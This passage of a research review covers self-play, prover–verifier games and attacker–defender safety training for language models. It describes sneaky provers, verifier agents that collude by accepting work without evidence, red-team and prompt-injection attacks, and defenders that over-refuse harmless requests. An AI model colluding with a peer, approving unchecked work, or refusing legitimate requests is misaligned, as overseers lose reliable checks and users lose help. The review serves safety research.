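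When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions got worse. A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

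That result is a warning for self-play with one model, where the prover and verifier are necessarily the same size. An opponent that can predict its verifier's mistakes should be good at finding them, but this helps only if the verifier can learn from what the opponent finds. In this experiment, the verifier apparently couldn't keep up.

The scheme needs labels for whether each solution is correct, both to reward the two roles and to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues left training without full labels to future work. If training rewarded agreement instead of using labels, the verifier could settle on a shared wrong answer, as solvers did on the code puzzles.

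### Separating the answer from the explanation

The legible prover was also less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the legible prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner's group had suggested that the model could work out its answer first and then write a legible solution, and Kim and Lee built a version of this.

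A solver is first trained for correct answers and then frozen. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it must write a solution that supports a wrong answer, and it is given the right answer so that it can avoid it. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must still keep the solver's answer, but training penalises it for making that answer more convincing than average.

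| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy in the third row is nearly the same as the solver's. The comparison with the ordinary game is not entirely fair, because the ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score.

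They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing errors. The decoupled game recovers the lost accuracy, but there is little evidence yet that it keeps the legibility gained in exchange for that accuracy. The models, Llama 2 7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, were also old by 2026.

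### Codes that only one partner understands

Changing partners is another way to expose a code when there is no opponent. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example, and it works until the driver goes to a country where people drive on the right.

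Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows how large the problem can be. Players see everyone's cards except their own and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. A player can use a turn to tell a partner which cards in the partner's hand have a certain colour or number. Experienced players also use these hints to convey more than their literal meaning.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of several methods. They compared each agent's score when paired with its training partner (self-play) to its score when paired with agents from separate runs of the same method (cross-play).

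| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents given standard training got nearly perfect scores with the partner they had trained with, but almost no points with agents from other runs. For example, one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run treated the same hint as "play your second card".

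Other-Play discourages such codes by relabelling the game for one player at random during training. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, which makes no difference to the rules. If π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, φ is a random relabelling and J is the expected score, training looks for the strategies that maximise

the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

A strategy that depends on what a particular colour means now fails most of the time, so training favours strategies that work under any labelling. Hu's group illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only a ninth of the time. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

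In the one-bit game, Other-Play would swap the meanings of 0 and 1 for one player half the time, so both perfect codes would average 50%. It would not relabel the factor in the prime-number game, because renaming 17 would change whether it divides 391. Relabelling therefore removes arbitrary codes but leaves evidence intact, provided someone has worked out which relabellings do not change the game.

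Other-Play doesn't remove every code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change that code. The card-prediction task, which trained agents to predict whether each card was playable, helped more than Other-Play alone. It ties the agents' behaviour to a fact about the game.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 people play with two of the agents. The average score was 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent from earlier work. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites later evidence that people preferred rule-based partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, even when the scores were similar. How well AI agents play with each other is therefore a poor guide to how well people can work with them.

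### Drifting away from English

Agents that communicate in words can develop private codes too. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The items had different values for each agent, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised negotiating to get better deals.

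When training changed both agents, their language diverged from human English, an effect often called language drift. The reward depended only on how the agents divided the items, so it did not favour ordinary English, and each agent could adapt to whatever the other had started to write. Lewis's group therefore froze one agent after imitation training. They also updated the other agent on human conversations once after every four updates from practice.

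These measures kept the language usable, but the improvement was partly specific to the frozen partner. Against that partner, the average score rose with practice from 5.4 out of 10 to 7.1. With people, it fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent's deals with people were slightly better than before, but it reached them less often (67% compared with 77%). Tactics that push a compliant partner into a deal may annoy people, who can walk away.

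### A light bulb or a look behind the wall

Current language models face the same choice between codes and evidence even without training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested several models in a game much like the one-bit game. The first player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off without losing points. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets the second player see the animal. Partners who agree on what the light means score 10 whichever meaning they use, but strangers do best by removing the wall and taking a certain 5 points.

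Many leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used it to mean a cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself but not when it was another model. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time until the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal, so the signal carried no information. The copies apparently relied on a shared understanding they didn't have.

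A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to consistently remove the wall. It also made them too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

Newer systems do much better in some games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models write a program to play a game and improve it by having it play with a copy of itself. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 with their training partner and 36 with partners from other runs. In the same two tests, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 198 and 197, and those by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 and 191.

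A model that practises with a copy of itself doesn't have to develop conventions that only the copies understand. Chirra and colleagues instructed models to write programs that would cooperate with independently developed partners, and kept the models' weights fixed. Two runs of one model might also agree because they began with the same habits, but the researchers report that programs written by different model families worked together too.

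### Two reviewers on one policy

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent experiment closest to this report's subject, in which two agents with the same weights (Qwen3.6-27B) check each other's work. In each of ten episodes, both agents solve a task with tools, exchange messages, and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after receiving the complete log of the other's tool calls. In the main test, however, the messages can carry only about 1,000 characters in total, while logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

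After each episode, both agents see a shared score, which gives 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. This rewards accurate verdicts, as the argument for opposition requires. But about 87% of the work is correct, so accepting it without checking earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, compared with 1.3 for following the rule.

The agents' notes from earlier episodes were enough to change their behaviour without any update to the weights. No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every one had done so by the sixth. Over the ten episodes, both agents accepted without the log 65% of the time. Luo's group call this collusion, though it can happen without either agent intending to deceive, much as a reviewer might stop reading because the work is usually fine.

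When a prover and verifier are competent partners, the verifier can earn most of its reward for accurate verdicts by approving everything, because most of the prover's work is right. An opponent would make wrong work common, so approving everything would earn less, which may be part of why opposition helps. Kirchner's verifiers trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would have been no better than guessing.

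A penalty for approving bad work seems an obvious remedy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting without evidence still earns more than rejecting whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty must be more than 11 times the ordinary reward at p = 0.87, 36 times at p = 0.95, and 196 times at p = 0.99. A fixed penalty therefore becomes less effective as the agents get better at their tasks.

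### Paying for evidence

PROVE bases the training reward on the evidence that reached the reviewer. A simple program checks whether the complete log appeared in the messages. The agents still see the original common score, but training updates their weights using the evidence-based reward.

| Evidence received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
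| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is better without the log, however reliable the partner is. A correct verdict reached with the log earns more than refusing to judge, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy when the log can get through.

Each step's reward depends on what the step affects. A message receives the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because it can help either agent verify the other's work. The notes an agent writes after an episode receive the reward of that agent's next verdict. The steps in which an agent solves its own task receive 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

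That last reward keeps training as a reviewer from making the agent a worse worker, since both roles share the same weights. After four updates, a version trained only as a reviewer, without that reward, solved 80.8% of its tasks, down from 85.8% for the untrained model, while the full method solved 86.7%. The full training used 192 interactions of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten new task sequences, each ten episodes long.

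| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept when the log can't be sent | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept when the log can't be sent | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accept after the complete log arrives | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

After training, the agents almost never accepted work without evidence, but they still accepted it when evidence was provided. The trained model also did better than all ten models in an earlier study of the same game, where joint acceptance rates ranged from 14% to 85%. Those models weren't trained in this environment, so the comparison mainly shows that choosing a stronger model isn't a substitute for training on the rule.

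Luo's group also tested agents with different partners, as Hu's group did with Hanabi. When a trained agent reviewed an untrained agent's work, it accepted the work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent still did so 69% of the time. The strictness therefore comes from the trained agent itself, not from a new convention between trained copies.

It is less certain that the agents became better at finding mistakes. They rejected 70% of faulty work after training, up from 25%, but this includes cases where the log couldn't be sent and the rule was to reject everything. The published figures imply that when the log could be sent, the share of verdicts that approved faulty work fell only from about 9% to 7.5%. Training mostly taught the agents to withhold approval when evidence was missing.

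PROVE has no adversarial role, and its agents share the reward for messages, yet they no longer approve each other's work by default. Training can therefore stop a pair from accepting claims without evidence even when neither agent opposes the other. The external anchor is a program that checks whether the log arrived, and neither agent can change its result. Luo and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend to rules whose evidence requires judgment to assess. A real system would also need to protect the logs, for example with signed records of each tool call, because an agent that can forge its log can satisfy the rule without doing the work.

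## Zero-sum self-play: Go programs and attacker-defender safety training

In the small prover–verifier games, verifiers learned to check evidence when they trained against an opponent, but not when they trained with a partner. Training against an opponent did not remove all shared blind spots in Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. Go programs that became superhuman by playing themselves have lost to opponents that an amateur can beat. Go should be the best case for this kind of training, because the rules decide who has won, so there is no learned judge to fool, and one player's win is exactly the other's loss.

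### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself. A single neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and KataGo uses both outputs to search possible continuations before it moves.

Wang's group trained a separate network, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. Using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

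The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The defended version was about as strong as the original, but a second adversary won all 1,048 games against it when the defended version played without search. The adversary still won 95.7% of games when the defended version used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. Against the original version with ten million search steps per move, the adversary won 72%. It wins by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones.

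Most amateurs can beat both adversaries, which succeed against KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness. The second adversary's strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the core vulnerability.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

When KataGo plays itself, both players use the same network, so they misjudge the same positions. Suppose the network rates a ring-shaped group as safe when it could be captured. The owner doesn't defend the group, and the opponent doesn't attack it because both expect an attack to fail. A capture would expose the mistake, but neither player tries to bring one about. Having opposite goals doesn't remove this shared blind spot, because the opponent has a reason to exploit the mistake but doesn't know it exists.

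Average results also hide such errors. If the mistake decided one self-play game in 100,000, correcting it would hardly change KataGo's record against itself, but an adversary that steers every game towards that position could win almost every time. Self-play weights an error by how often it comes up in self-play, which can be very different from how often an opponent can force it.

More search helped surprisingly little, probably because the same network guides the search. If the network rates the losing line as safe, the search is unlikely to explore that line further.

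### What an equilibrium guarantees

The usual argument for zero-sum self-play relies on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In one, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the other's past strategies.

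Real training falls short of this in two ways. First, it finds only an improvement that the current network can discover, rather than the best response among all strategies. A program that has stopped improving against itself may still lose to a strategy it has never tried.

Second, a player can learn to beat its latest opponent without getting closer to an equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, a player that always learns to beat its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It never learns the equilibrium, which is to play each with probability one third. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become less important in games like Go as players get stronger. The KataGo result is a clear exception, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

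Exploitability measures a program's distance from equilibrium by how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against perfect play. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound, and failing to train one doesn't prove that a program is safe.

### One model as attacker and defender

Language-model developers use a similar game for safety training. Red-teaming means looking for requests that make a model behave harmfully so that developers can fix the problem. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender using the same weights.

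Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request from a dataset. As attacker, the model rewrites the request so that a harmful one is harder to recognise or a harmless one looks suspicious. The model then replies to the rewritten request as defender. In both roles, it reasons privately before it writes. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

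The defender earns one part of its reward for a harmless reply and the other for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It loses the same amounts for the opposite behaviour. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. If both parts have a weight of 1, the results are as follows:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
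| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Two further rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles are rewarded for following the required format, and the attacker is also rewarded for preserving the intent of the original request. As in SPIRAL, the program standardises rewards separately for each role. Liu's group found this critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

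### The theorem and its conditions

The safety theorem concerns a simpler game, in which the defender receives a score r and the attacker receives −r. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe reply scores at least 0. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already hold the defender's average score to −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair wasn't an equilibrium.

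This argument requires that the attacker can choose any prompt and that a refusal always counts as safe. It also assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee. They treat the extra rewards for format and intent as limits on the allowed strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits.

A defender may be safe at equilibrium but useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simplified game has some equilibria in which the defender refuses everything and others in which it is both safe and as helpful as possible, and the theorem applies to both.

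The full Self-RedTeam reward discourages blanket refusal better than the simplified one. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker would do best to send harmless requests, and the defender could then raise its reward from 0 to 2 by answering them. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium under the full reward, provided that the attacker can send harmless requests and the classifier labels them correctly.

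*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender on 5,000 harmful goals, and an outside judge gives the defender full marks for a refusal. The method also stores past failures and trains on them again, which helps the model remember how to handle earlier attacks. Six attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded between 39% and 95% of the time before training and at most 3% of the time afterward. Nothing in the reward stops the defender from refusing every request, so these low rates need to be read alongside a test of harmless requests.

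### When the judge is wrong

In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the classifier. If a reply is harmful but the classifier labels it harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it. Even a perfect equilibrium can therefore include harmful replies that the classifier misses.

If the classifier instead labels some harmless replies as harmful, the attacker earns a reward by steering conversations towards them. The defender then learns to avoid safe and possibly useful answers.

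If the classifier labels a harmful request as harmless, the reward may no longer favour refusing over a harmful answer. Suppose both parts of the reward have a weight of 1. A refusal earns +1 for being harmless and −1 for refusing, while a harmful answer earns −1 for harm and +1 for answering, so both total 0. A harmless answer earns a total of 2.

To test whether their results depended on one classifier, Liu's group trained a model with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 measures, most of them scored by WildGuard or against fixed benchmark labels. Other models judged the tests with adaptive attacks. The safety gains therefore don't come only from errors specific to WildGuard, but this test can't rule out errors that many judges share, like those in Zhou's maths experiment.

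### How much safer the defender became

An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep repeating whatever works. In Liu's comparison, such an attacker came to use one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play, where the defender also trained. Self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure that compares sentence meanings. The attacker trained alone increasingly changed the intent of the original request, which makes its high success rate less informative.

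Defenders improved too. In the table, the two versions with conversation practice also trained on ordinary helpful replies written by the starting model. The defender-only version trained on a fixed set of requests. The harmful requests in the first column come from WildJailbreak, a dataset of disguised requests.

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | AlpacaEval win rate |
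|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, with conversation practice | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversation practice | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |

Self-play protected the model better than a fixed set of requests did. The defender hadn't simply learned to refuse, since it still complied with harmless requests at high rates. Without the conversation practice, however, its ordinary answers got much worse.

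The defender still fell far short of the theorem's zero failures. In training, it gave harmless replies to its own attacker almost 100% of the time, yet the final 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the disguised requests. An outside attack system that adapts over several turns succeeded on 76% of its 50 goals against the starting model and 66% against the trained one, a difference of only five goals. As with KataGo, a good record in self-play is weak evidence of how a model will do against a determined outside attacker.

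### Opposed updates to the same weights

Shared weights may also weaken the attacker through gradient conflict, where the two roles' updates push the same weight in opposite directions. If the defender's update would raise a weight by 3 units and the attacker's would lower it by 2, the combined update raises it by 1, which is the wrong direction for the attacker.

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, the combined update for an attack y_A and a reply y_D is the average of

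r(y_A, y_D) × [∇ log π_θ(y_D | y_A) − ∇ log π_θ(y_A)].

The first term trains the defender and the second trains the attacker. If the reply is safe and r is positive, the update makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the reply is unsafe, the update does the opposite. Although the rewards add up to zero, the terms don't automatically cancel, because each changes only the probability of its own role's text. The terms conflict when the same weights affect both kinds of text.

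Let g_A and g_D be the gradients for the attacker and the defender. A small defender update of size η changes the model's attack performance against a fixed defender by about η⟨g_A, g_D⟩, so when the inner product is negative, improving the defence weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the shared model then moves towards self-consistency, in which its attacks no longer seriously challenge its defence.

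*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) later measured the conflict by calculating both gradients for conversations between an attacker and a defender based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It reports the cosine between the gradients, which is about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The table gives results for harmful requests.

| Model and weights | Average cosine | Conversations with a negative cosine |
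|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles, shared weights | −0.0100 | 66% |
| Separately trained roles, gradients on the shared weights | −0.0051 | 60% |
| Separately trained roles, each role's own weights | −0.0001 | 53% |

The first result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and two checks point to the opposed rewards as the cause. Pairing an attacker's gradient with a defender's gradient from a different conversation gave a slightly positive cosine. Ignoring the rewards and training each role's text to be more likely raised the cosine to 0.059. So the two roles' writing has something in common, and the opposed rewards make their gradients conflict.

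The conflict was also small. A cosine of −0.01 corresponds to an angle of 90.6 degrees, compared with 90 for unrelated gradients. With a reward based only on the final verdict, the cosine was about −0.057, a stronger conflict but still far from direct opposition. Small effects can accumulate over a long run, but these measurements don't show that conflict makes self-play collapse.

### Do separate adapters help?

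The proposed remedy is to freeze the base model and train a separate small adapter for each role. Each role's updates then change only its own adapter, so training the attacker can't directly undo anything the defender has learned. The two roles' rewards are still opposed, as the second row of the table shows.

*The Attacker in the Mirror* reports that attackers trained with separate adapters had a success rate about 10% higher in direct contests with Self-RedTeam. When both methods' attackers faced the same untrained model, the advantage was about 15%. The defenders did as well as Self-RedTeam's or better on several safety benchmarks, with the clearest gains in smaller models. These results favour separate adapters, but Self-RedTeam differs both in sharing weights between the roles and in training all of the model's weights. Comparing two adapters with one shared adapter would better isolate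 the effect of sharing.

*Reflections and Fragments* extends the method to multi-turn conversations and newer models. Training the defender lowered the untrained model's attack success rate on held-out goals from 17.0% to 7.7% for Qwen and from 63.0% to 48.5% for Gemma. The trained defenders also refused more harmless requests. On one benchmark, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma.

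The benefits didn't always carry over to a different kind of attack. The success rate of one attack not used in training fell from 73% to 61% against Gemma but only from 28% to 27% against Qwen. For both models, the judge during training was another copy of the same frozen base model, so separating the attacker from the defender can't remove a blind spot that both share with the judge.

The two roles may also share some blind spots, because both adapters build on the same frozen weights. *Agon* (2026) describes a competition between two such adapters and encourages them to diverge by giving them different starting values and updates. It hypothesizes that their blind spots differ but does not measure this.

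Sharing weights can also help. *ANCORA* (2026), on training with checkable reasoning tasks, argues that separating the roles avoids gradient conflict but removes the stabilising influence each role has on the other. It reports that sharing helped in its setting, where one model writes both specifications and programs, although earlier work on tool use found that it hurt.

Another option is to change the rewards. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender with rewards that weren't strictly zero-sum, and they report that the defender became both more helpful and harder to attack. Safety training evidently doesn't need zero-sum rewards, as long as the attacker still gains by exposing real failures.

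### Why one defender was not enough

OpenAI used a separate attacker on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. The main target was prompt injection, in which untrusted text, such as part of an email or web page, is written to make a model disobey its user or developer.

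The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, but gets nothing if it breaks strict limits on what it may change. In the prompt-injection tasks, the defender has to ignore the attack and also complete its original job, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to do anything. For some tasks, a program checks the result, for example whether the model revealed a secret PIN, so that part of the reward doesn't depend on a learned judge.

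In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the defender too doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the attacker still needs only one approach that works on that defender. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were robust to different kinds of attack.

If nine defenders each have a different weakness, an attacker that knows only one attack beats just one of them, so training against the whole group rewards learning to find each defender's weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

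OpenAI also checked for the cycling seen in rock–paper–scissors by pitting attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost all the defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others. They were also more likely to settle on a few strategies, as Liu's group found on a smaller scale.

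OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and the success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 also resisted all but one of the contest's human-written attacks, and OpenAI attributes the exception to a grading error. On the hardest attacks and on task types held out of training, its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

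The comparison with earlier models partly favours GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6. The human-written attacks are more independent, but they come from a 2025 contest, before GPT-5.6 existed. A harder test would be to freeze the finished model and train a new attacker specifically to beat it, as in the Go experiment.
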